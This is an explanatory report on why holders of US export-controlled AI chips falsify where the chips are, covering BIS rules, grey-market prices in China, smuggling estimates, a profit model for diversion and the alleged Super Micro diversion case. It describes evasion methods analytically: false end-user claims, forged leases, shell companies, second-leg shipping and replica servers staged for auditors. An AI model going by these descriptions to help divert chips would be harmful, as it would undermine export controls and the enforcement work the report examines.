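# Why holders of export-controlled AI chips falsify where the chips are

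## The controls, the chips and what a false location is

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run large AI models. The United States requires sellers to get a government licence before sending the most powerful ones to certain countries, to certain buyers or for certain uses. Some of these chips reach excluded places and users anyway, and the people who sell, hold or use them then have reason to lie about where the chips are. Their gain from lying depends on the rule they want to escape, and it affects how much effort they will put into the lie.

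The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. A controlled chip is an AI chip, or a server containing such chips, that needs a US licence for at least some destinations, users or uses.

### Which chips, and why

BIS announced its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it argued that China was using such chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS tied its case more closely to AI, writing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance tools.

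Performance decides whether a chip falls under the controls. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2022 rule combined a performance limit with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to National Law Review, the October 2023 rule replaced the data-exchange limit with one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Density matters because a buyer can wire many small chips together. Export Compliance Daily reports that the 2023 limits cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and can cover a dense chip with a TPP as low as 1,600. BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

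A controlled chip may be in China legally. According to Baker McKenzie, since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed licence applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it used to presume denial. The seller must meet conditions that include third-party testing in the United States and checks on the customer. An inspector who learns where a chip is therefore still has to find out what its licence allows.

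### Where a seller needs a licence

The country rule at first covered China, and soon Macau as well. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to countries that it lists for national security or missile-technology concerns or that are under a US arms embargo, excluding close partners. Mayer Brown's *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing* counts 40 additional countries. BIS cited reports that "countries of concern have used third countries to divert or access restricted items". For most of the added countries without an arms embargo, it presumed that it would approve license applications, since it mainly wanted to see the shipments.

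From 17 November 2023, the same rule also required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knew they were destined for a company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS feared that Chinese firms would otherwise set up data centres abroad and train their models there. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter could need a licence without being certain who the chips were for.

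In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. BIS never enforced the rule, and in May 2025, under the Trump administration, it said it would not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period afterwards in which companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. The headquarters test was also unclear. Quartz (2026) described the question as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end chips. On 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that such companies needed a licence wherever they were and had needed one since November 2023.

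For most of three years, a seller could ship controlled chips to a company in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil without any licence that BIS was enforcing, unless the chips were for a firm headquartered in China. This made those countries useful to anyone who wanted chips in China. A reseller who declared China as the destination had to apply for a licence and could expect a refusal, whereas one who declared a buyer in Malaysia did not have to apply, so no BIS official examined the deal before the servers left. If the papers looked ordinary, the exporter also lacked the "knowledge" that would have triggered the headquarters test. Sending the chips on to China was still illegal, but the law could be enforced only if someone noticed the shipment. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy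 (IAPS), that officials had no reliable way to learn where the chips were deployed.

These countries were also believable destinations. South-East Asia has large data centres, and Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's newest chips were renting time on them there. A large order from the region is therefore weak evidence of diversion by itself. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, is a disputed case. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any. Purchase totals cannot settle the dispute, because they would be the same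 whether the chips stayed in Malaysia or moved on.

### The five-country rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which in BIS's view present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting other senior officials. A separate part of the rule covers data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

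Officials will review applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they will weigh the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A shipment needs no licence under this part of the rule if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company can keep sending chips to its data centre in Johor. In exchange, the exporter must report to BIS every month, naming the parties and their parents, the ultimate destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report need not identify individual chips, which limits what BIS can later check against it.

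The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, including transfers inside one of the five countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that shipments already on their way could go ahead on the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and has stayed with the same company does not need a new licence just because of the country it is in, but it may need one if that company transfers it to another company in Malaysia.

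It is too early to know how diverters will adapt, but the rule changes which false claims are useful to them. Naming an independent Malaysian buyer no longer avoids a licence application, but claiming an American parent company would, as would naming a buyer in a country that is not on any of the lists. BIS seems to expect diverters to start naming buyers in unlisted countries, given the power to add countries and its warning that governments which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

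### What counts as a false location

Diversion means transferring a controlled chip to a place, user or use other than the one declared or authorised. Smuggling is diversion in which the chip physically crosses a border without the required licence. Much diversion involves no smuggling. For example, a seller might declare servers for a Malaysian company, and a Chinese company's subsidiary might then take them over in the same building. The chips would still be at the declared location, so even a perfect location check would not detect the diversion.

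The scope of this sort of diversion is contested. In the November 2026 rule, BIS stated that chips are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company if that company bought them indirectly or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that the 2023 rule had always meant this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) treats the statement as an expansion presented as a clarification, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS may therefore regard some arrangements that companies took to be lawful rentals as violations.

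The holder is whoever has physical control of a chip at a given moment, such as a reseller, a data-centre operator or the final user. A reseller may need a false story to last only until the buyer has paid, while an operator may have to maintain one for as long as the chips run.

Location verification is any method by which an outside party checks where a chip is without relying only on the holder's word. Examples include an inspector's visit and the hidden trackers that US authorities have reportedly placed in some chip shipments, a practice The Tech Portal mentions. Brass and Aarne are interested in checks that the chip itself takes part in, and they favour timing how long a chip takes to exchange messages with trusted computers at known places.

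Such a check needs some assurance about which chip is answering, or a holder could let a chip in Singapore answer for one in Shenzhen. Attestation provides this through cryptographic proof that an answer comes from a particular chip. The IAPS report compares this with mobile phones, each of which has a unique number that the network can check against a list of stolen handsets. The chip's location has to be measured separately, and the verifier needs a record to compare it with. A chip registry would provide this record in a central list of each chip's identity, owner and declared location. Brass and Aarne discussed the registry in 2024 as a proposal by other researchers.

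Location spoofing means making a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. A holder can do it with documents, with substitute hardware that stands in for the missing chips, or with false signals. A false claim on paper, such as an invented end user or a wrong delivery address, doesn't involve the chip itself and works wherever officials rely on paper. The holder usually makes the claim once, around the time of sale. A false signal is useful only if someone is measuring the chip's location remotely, and the holder has to maintain it through every later check. It also takes technical skill that forging shipping papers does not. So even plentiful evidence that people falsify documents does not show that they could or would falsify a signal.

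A chip's false location can be a specific place or anywhere plausible outside the country. Brass and Aarne imagine a Russian company that runs a chip in Kaliningrad but makes it appear to be in Gdańsk, about 100 kilometres away, and a Chinese company that only needs its chip to appear plausibly outside China. The Chinese company has the easier task, unless the verifier has a registry entry and expects the chip at one specific site.

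Withholding means giving no location answer. A holder can disconnect the chip or block its messages, which leaves the verifier with no false statement to disprove. Silence also has innocent explanations, such as a broken server, a network fault or a machine that is switched off. But regulators could treat silence as suspicious, and IAPS lists chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among those that would deserve investigation. Withholding may be enough if the worst consequence is a letter asking for an explanation. It would not work against a region lock, which disables or slows a chip when its location is forbidden or cannot be confirmed. The holder would then need a convincing false answer to keep the chip running normally.

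### Four motives, unequally documented

Brass and Aarne write in a footnote that people who have chips might give misleading locations to avoid being caught smuggling, to avoid remote shutdown by regulators, to evade "taxes to internalize safety externalities", or to evade other additional scrutiny. Such taxes would make chip users pay for risks that their computing imposes on other people. The footnote doesn't explain how any of these motives would work or how common they are, and its wording ("may include") allows for other motives.

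Hiding smuggling is the only well-documented reason for falsifying the location of AI chips. The export controls on these chips have existed since 2022, and US prosecutors have brought cases over false destinations.

Avoiding remote shutdown presupposes a chip that a regulator can shut down. In 2024, Brass and Aarne described remote locking or throttling as a future possibility, once manufacturers had built in the necessary mechanisms. The safety tax is also a proposal, and the footnote cites no existing example. No government collects such a tax, so nobody can yet have lied about a chip's location to avoid it.

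A false location or a false headquarters could also spare a company some other scrutiny, such as licence reviews and the new monthly reports, which are burdensome. But the five-country licence and the reports that go with its exclusion date only from 19 November 2026, so there has been little time for evidence to emerge of anyone giving false information to avoid these duties.

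## What a diverted chip is worth, and what a false location adds

Smuggling controlled chips is profitable because the same server sells for more in China than elsewhere. The price gap has varied widely. It may have been as small as 15% for Nvidia's newest servers in late 2025, but in November 2026 traders in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the US price. Falsifying a chip's location protects the diverter's profit, so the value of doing so depends on the size of the gap and the risk of getting caught.

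### Prices in China

Most of the price evidence comes from journalists who talked to Chinese traders. Chinese law lets people buy and sell the chips once they are in the country, so traders advertise openly and quote prices to strangers.

Markups on smuggled chips in 2024 are hard to estimate. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) concluded from press reports that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. But they also estimated that smugglers made about $140 million on three reported deals, which is hard to reconcile with a small markup. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists individual orders from that period. One order of about 2,000 chips would have cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer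 and sold for $103 million, a markup of over 100%. Another order, of 4,800 chips, would have cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a markup of under 30%.

The Financial Times investigated the trade in July 2025 using sales contracts and company filings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, the newspaper found that a rack of eight B200s, Nvidia's most powerful chip at the time, cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan in China. That was about 50% above the US price and gave the seller a profit of more than $100,000 per rack.

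The best price series is for servers with eight B300s, a newer chip that Nvidia began shipping in September 2025. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, gives about 4 million yuan for late 2025 and 7 million for April. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* cites a Financial Times figure of more than 8 million yuan for the middle of the year. There are two sets of price quotes for November. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* summarises a Washington Post reporter's visit to a Shenzhen electronics market, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) relays what three resellers told the South China Morning Post.

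| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 8 × B200 | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | 8 × B300 | about $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 8 × B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | 8 × B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | 8 × B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 | Tom's Hardware |
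| November 2026 | 8 × B300 | $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | Freedom Bunker |

The two November multiples differ mostly because the US price varies with the manufacturer and the configuration. The sources agree on a Chinese price of about $3 million, but this is an asking price, and sellers have an interest in quoting high. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* notes that the New York Post could not verify the online listings it had found, and that people in the trade warned of middlemen and scammers. A price that several resellers quote to different newspapers is better evidence than a video on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, but it does not show how many servers sold at that price.

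Prices for older and smaller equipment rose too. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and mid-2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Thubron reports that the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups like for its large memory, rose from 50,000 to 130,000 yuan. Buyers were evidently short of computing power in general, not just the latest model.

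The asking prices in the table are for servers without Nvidia's support, so they already account for the risk that a server breaks down with no warranty. Nvidia told Reuters that it gives diverted systems no service or support, and that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" as systems grow larger and more complex. Tom's Hardware infers from the number of chips on sale in 2025 that buyers and sellers had found other ways to maintain them.

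### How many chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published estimates all extrapolate from a fairly small set of reported cases. An early estimate turned out far too low. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected a few hundred controlled chips to reach China that year. They thought smugglers who aimed for large quantities could move about 5,500 in 2025, with a 95% range from 150 to 200,000.

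Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities and calculates the total. In their main scenario, 38 to 150 small vendors buy through shell companies and each sell between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips a year each, give roughly 120,000 chips. In a second scenario, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route mattered, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

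The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many vendors there are and how much each one sells. There is some evidence for the number of vendors. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors advertising online and reached 25 of them, and Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese websites. Sales per vendor are much harder to know, because reporters are more likely to hear about large orders and the most professional smugglers may not advertise at all. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

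The Financial Times finding covers a shorter period and is better documented. The newspaper concluded that at least $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in the three months after April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The sum is a minimum because it includes only sales the newspaper could trace. Epoch AI converts it into about 24,000 chips.

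Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, the most recent, puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power, so a chip several times as powerful as Nvidia's H100 counts as several H100s. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate combines two calculations. One adds up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, scales up the sum to account for unnoticed cases, and gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of vendors inside China by sales per vendor and gives 700,000.

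The two calculations roughly agree, and CNAS's figure for 2024 is similar in size to a later one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement lends the estimates some support, but they share much of their data. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 from CNAS. In the diversion calculation, two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power. One is the US prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. The other is the disputed case of Megaspeed, where the estimate relies on the gap between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. If both allegations turned out to be greatly exaggerated, the diversion calculation would lose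 most of its basis, though the vendor calculation would still indicate a large trade.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim was hard to defend even then, given the contracts the Financial Times obtained soon afterwards, and later indictments make it harder. Nvidia has also said that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald and Fist take this point seriously because widespread smuggling could lead the US government to close more export markets to Nvidia. But they also think chip companies have had little reason to find out where their products end up.

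C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One route it identifies is direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. Buyers whose purchases appear in public records are not hiding the chips from their own government. The people who need a false location are mostly outside China or deal with suppliers outside it.

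### When diversion pays

A simple model shows what a false location contributes. Suppose a diverter buys a server for c and can sell it in China for s. The authorities catch the deal with probability p, in which case the diverter loses the server and pays a penalty F. The expected profit is

(1 − p)(s − c) − p(c + F) = s − c − p(s + F)

Diversion pays on average as long as

p < (s − c) / (s + F)

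In an invented example, a server costs 100 and sells for 150. If the authorities catch the deal, the diverter loses the 150 and pays a penalty of 100. The diverter can therefore expect to profit only if they think the risk of being caught is below 50/250, or 20%.

If a false location lowers the risk from p1 to p2, the expected profit rises by (p1 − p2)(s + F). With the same invented numbers, a fall from 30% to 10% adds 0.2 × 250 = 50. The lie is worth at most this increase, and less if the diverter would have stayed out without it. At a risk of 30%, the deal loses 25 on average, so a sensible diverter would stay out and earn nothing. With the false location, the deal makes 25 on average, so the diverter should spend no more than 25 on the lie.

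The B300 prices show how much the limit on p has moved, but calculating it requires a value for the penalty, F. Grunewald and Fist write that several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, about twice the value of orders they describe, such as those for $103 million and $120 million. The table gives the limit for a penalty of that size and for a smaller one equal to the server's US price.

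| Date | c | s | Limit on p if F = c | Limit on p if F = 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $570,000 | 7% | 4% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 29% | 15% |
| November 2026 | $550,000 | $3 million | 69% | 27% |

With the smaller penalty, a false location that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would have been useless in late 2025, because the deal would still have lost money at 10%. In April 2026 it would have turned a deal that roughly broke even into one that made about $295,000. By November a diverter would have gone ahead even at 30%, and the false location would have added $710,000 per server. Higher prices therefore justify spending more on deception, which weakens any location check that relies on cheating being too expensive. But with the larger penalty, if F is always twice the sale price, the highest risk at which a deal breaks even can never exceed one third,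 however high the price climbs.

These figures overstate the diverter's profit. The cost c in the table is only the US price, but a diverter also pays brokers, shippers and shell companies, and shares the final price with resellers in China. Part of the markup is payment for risk. If diverters can enter and leave the trade freely, they will keep entering until the expected profit is close to zero, and the price will settle near the point where p equals the limit. A high price could then mean that smuggling has become more dangerous, that Chinese demand has grown, or both. Reuters's sources described both in April 2026, saying that a crackdown had dried up supply while Chinese technology companies were scrambling for computing power.

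A false destination given at the time of sale makes the purchase possible, so it is worth the whole expected profit from the deal. The model understates this value because a false location in it only lowers the chance of getting caught. The formula with p1 and p2 fits later lies better, such as a story for an inspector who visits after the servers have gone.

The model also leaves out repeat deals, although diverters rarely do only one. At a risk of 10% per deal, someone who does ten deals has a 35% chance of never getting caught, and Epoch AI points out that investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover the earlier transactions. So F grows with every server already sold, and a diverter with a long record has more to protect with a false location than a beginner does.

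If the buyer pays before the authorities seize the server, the diverter keeps s and loses only the penalty, which raises the limit on p from 20% to 50% with the invented numbers. The buyer then bears the loss of the server and will presumably want a discount or a guarantee.

F does not include the risk of prison. A company can treat a fine as a business cost and spread it over a thousand servers, but an executive can't do that with a prison sentence. Some people will refuse to take part at any price the market offers, while others live where they think US prosecutors can't reach them. The people Reuters interviewed said that scarcity followed the US prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026. That timing is consistent with the prosecution deterring people who had something to lose, but the crackdown may simply have cut off a supply route.

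### Enforcement and penalties

No one has measured p directly. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range from 10% to 60% in one part of its report and 10% to 80% in another. It based the 25% largely on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Detection here includes a newspaper article about missing chips, and a case can become public without anyone losing a server or paying a fine, so the p in the model should be lower than 25%. The July 2025 prices fit with this, because the trade was flourishing when the limit on p was 20%, given a 50% markup and a penalty equal to the server's US price.

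BIS's limited resources also suggest that the risk to smugglers is low. Grunewald and Fist put its 2024 enforcement budget for all the goods it controls at $55 million, less than half of what they think smugglers earned on the three reported deals. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers among its own staff as of May 2024. Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Smugglers can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it.

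BIS's total budget was $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and the White House had asked for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 it requested $450 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap, and in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) they recommend checks that private companies can carry out alongside BIS. BIS already expects exporters to do some of this work. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes guidance on common diversion tactics and on warning signs specific to data centres.

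The law allows large penalties, but who faces them depends on what that person knew and where they are. An exporter is criminally liable only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company without showing that it knew of the violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it is reluctant to do so. They conclude that the law encourages companies to check only as much as they need to avoid legal trouble. But under BIS's guidance, according to Avellar and Grunewald, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and exporters may not deliberately avoid information. A convincing false destination removes those signs, so it also protects a careless supplier.

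Resellers outside the United States are also liable under US export law. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an indictment and usually extradition. If a foreign shell company has no assets that the US government can seize, its F is close to zero, however large the legal penalty. With the invented numbers from above, the limit on p would rise from 20% to 33%, and the loss of the server would be the only deterrent. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of smuggling cases, so US authorities are reaching some people. Many of those they haven't reached may consider the risk small.

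Rewards for informants could change p for less money than new inspectors could. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill for a whistleblower programme at BIS in April 2025. Grunewald and Fist suggest modelling such a programme on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. On a penalty of $200 million, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million, probably more than most employees or brokers could expect to make from the scheme. Forged papers and a false signal can deceive an official who has never seen the servers, but they offer little protection against an informant such as an employee who packed the servers and knows where they went.

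### What legal supply does to the price

A Chinese company will pay a smuggler's price only if it can't get similar computing power more cheaply some other way. Licensed imports, rented servers abroad and Chinese-made chips should all hold s down and so reduce what a diverter can gain from a false location.

The H20 is the closest thing to a test of how licensed imports affect demand for smuggled chips. Demand for smuggled B200s rose sharply after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. When Nvidia announced in July that licences would soon follow, the market slowed, although some buyers still wanted the faster B200. Epoch AI also thinks the announcement reduced demand for smuggled chips at first. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered. The test therefore lasted a few weeks and measured the effect of the announcement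 more than that of deliveries.

Licensed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, should have provided a better legal alternative to smuggled chips. But in April 2026, according to Reuters, no H200s had been shipped to China because the US and Chinese governments, which had both approved the exports, disagreed about the conditions. By mid-year, Tom's Hardware was reporting a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips. Reuters named the uncertainty over the H200 as one reason for the jump in B300 prices. The number of licences US officials have approved is a poor guide to how much legal supply competes with smugglers, since China can hold up the chips at its border.

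People who expect legal sales to reduce smuggling can cite the H20 episode and basic economics. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird listed a shortage of legal chips among the causes of smuggling. The price of old A100 servers fits this view, since it tripled while newer chips that buyers could have imported legally were stuck at the border. If H200s arrived in large numbers, few people would pay a premium for a smuggled H200, H100 or A100.

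The opposing argument is that legal sales do not reduce demand for better chips. The US government allows exports only of chips less advanced than the best available, and each new generation widens the difference. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best one that companies could legally export to China. Licensing the H200 narrowed that gap, but the B300 still cannot be legally exported there. A company that competes with American laboratories may want B300s even if it already has plenty of H200s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticizes the policy for a different reason. It accepts that H200 sales ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term, but finds no sign that they are slowing China's move to its own chips.

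The two views are compatible if legal sales mainly affect the chip models that are legal or close to it. Licensed H200s would then make it pointless to smuggle similar chips and would draw some buyers away from smuggled B300s, but the most determined buyers would remain. There is too little evidence so far to say how many would leave and how many would stay.

Renting servers abroad was an easy alternative to smuggling until the November 2026 rule restricted it. Nvidia also asked its partners to stop server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Freedom Bunker reports that the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 15 million to 22 million yuan within a few months, and that B300 rental rates there rose nearly 10% after mid-November. The rule probably pushed some companies that had rented abroad towards the grey market, but it can't explain the whole increase,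 since prices had been climbing all year.

Outside China the rule had the opposite effect. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale afterwards. The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell by 7%, to $7.19. At that rate, the $3 million that a Chinese buyer pays for one server would rent eight B300s in the United States continuously for about six years. In the model, the rule raised s inside China and may have lowered c outside it, which widens the gap between them just as diverters lose some of their usual supply routes. One trader expected the stock already in China to run out within two or three months and thought it would be very hard to bring in more after that.

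Chinese-made chips have so far not kept down the price of smuggled Nvidia chips. In April 2026, Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that big Chinese technology companies were rushing to get Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform very well. By December, several of these companies were moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Yet the price of a smuggled B300 server rose more than fivefold in a year. This may be partly because the two kinds of chip serve different purposes. Tom's Hardware suggests that other chips can run finished models about as well as Nvidia's, but that training a leading model takes thousands of B300s. Switching chips would also require many Chinese developers to adapt programs they wrote for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

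## How diverters falsify location today: paperwork and staged inspections

Diverters mostly falsify a chip's location with ordinary business documents, such as purchase orders, leases and shipping papers. In the largest of the criminal cases below, they allegedly also filled warehouses with fake servers to deceive inspectors who were coming to check the real ones.

### Who has to believe the story

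A server with eight H100s that ends up in a Chinese data centre starts with Nvidia, which designs the chips, and a company such as Super Micro or Dell, which builds the server. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from the server builder to the customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder. Others buy from one of many small resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro.

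The server builder is usually the first to receive the false destination, in a purchase order and a statement about who will use the server and where. The order goes ahead only if the builder's compliance staff find nothing wrong with the statement. Staff who ask hard questions and block the order have to justify an immediate lost sale to their colleagues in sales, and can point only to a fine that BIS might have imposed if a bad order had gone through.

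A distributor knows even less, because it normally sells to a reseller and may never deal with the final customer. Under current law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the server unless they had "knowledge" of the plan. Each extra company in the chain makes it easier for the companies at the top to sincerely believe the story they are told. A large distributor would still be foolish to join in knowingly, because it would risk its whole business in US technology for the profit on a few orders.

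The reseller often makes up the story about where the chips are. Resellers who know the real destination can lose the servers, pay a fine and go to prison. How much these penalties matter depends on where the resellers live and keep their money.

The shipping papers then have to match. Before a US export leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, files the details electronically with the government, where BIS and customs officials can read them. The papers for the first leg can be mostly true. The server does travel to Kuala Lumpur, so an official who checks whether it arrived there finds nothing wrong, but the papers falsely claim that it will stay. It leaves for China on a second set of papers, which US officials cannot easily get without help from a foreign government or company. A forwarder who arranges both legs could face charges, while one who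 handles only the first may know nothing about the second and risk little.

A company in the declared country also has to pose as the final customer. It claims to own the servers and should have a building with enough space and electricity for them. It has to maintain this claim after delivery, because an auditor who wants to see the servers will ask the company that supposedly has them. If the auditor is not convinced, the company may get no more servers, and investigators have a reason to look into the earlier deliveries.

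The actual user in China can see where the servers are, so nobody has to deceive them. The user's main risks are commercial. US authorities may seize a server that the user has already paid for, and Nvidia will not service it if it arrives. A large Chinese company that does business abroad has more to lose from publicity, so it has a reason to keep its name off every document.

Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as having low effectiveness. They think such checks work on their own only against people of low to moderate sophistication, because documents are easy to forge and companies can hide their owners. Licence applications and export filings also show how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many are in the building today. Most buyers have no legal duty to keep an inventory log, so an inspector has to count the chips on site to find out whether they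 are still there.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. The men were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment.

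Prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2025 the men directed a South-East Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025.

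Liaw and Chang worked for the seller, Super Micro, so they allegedly had to deceive their own colleagues first. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that as Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of helping Company-1's executives manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases.

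The leases were supposed to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for everything it was buying. If there had been no leases, an auditor could have doubted the story without counting any servers. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector with no list of serial numbers can still tell that something is wrong if the building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

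When Super Micro held an audit in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly already gone to China, and the defendants had put non-working replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of these replicas during the scheme. Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers, which helped because nobody expects a server in a warehouse to be switched on. If the company had claimed to be running a data centre, the replicas would have needed power, cooling and a plausible amount of network traffic.

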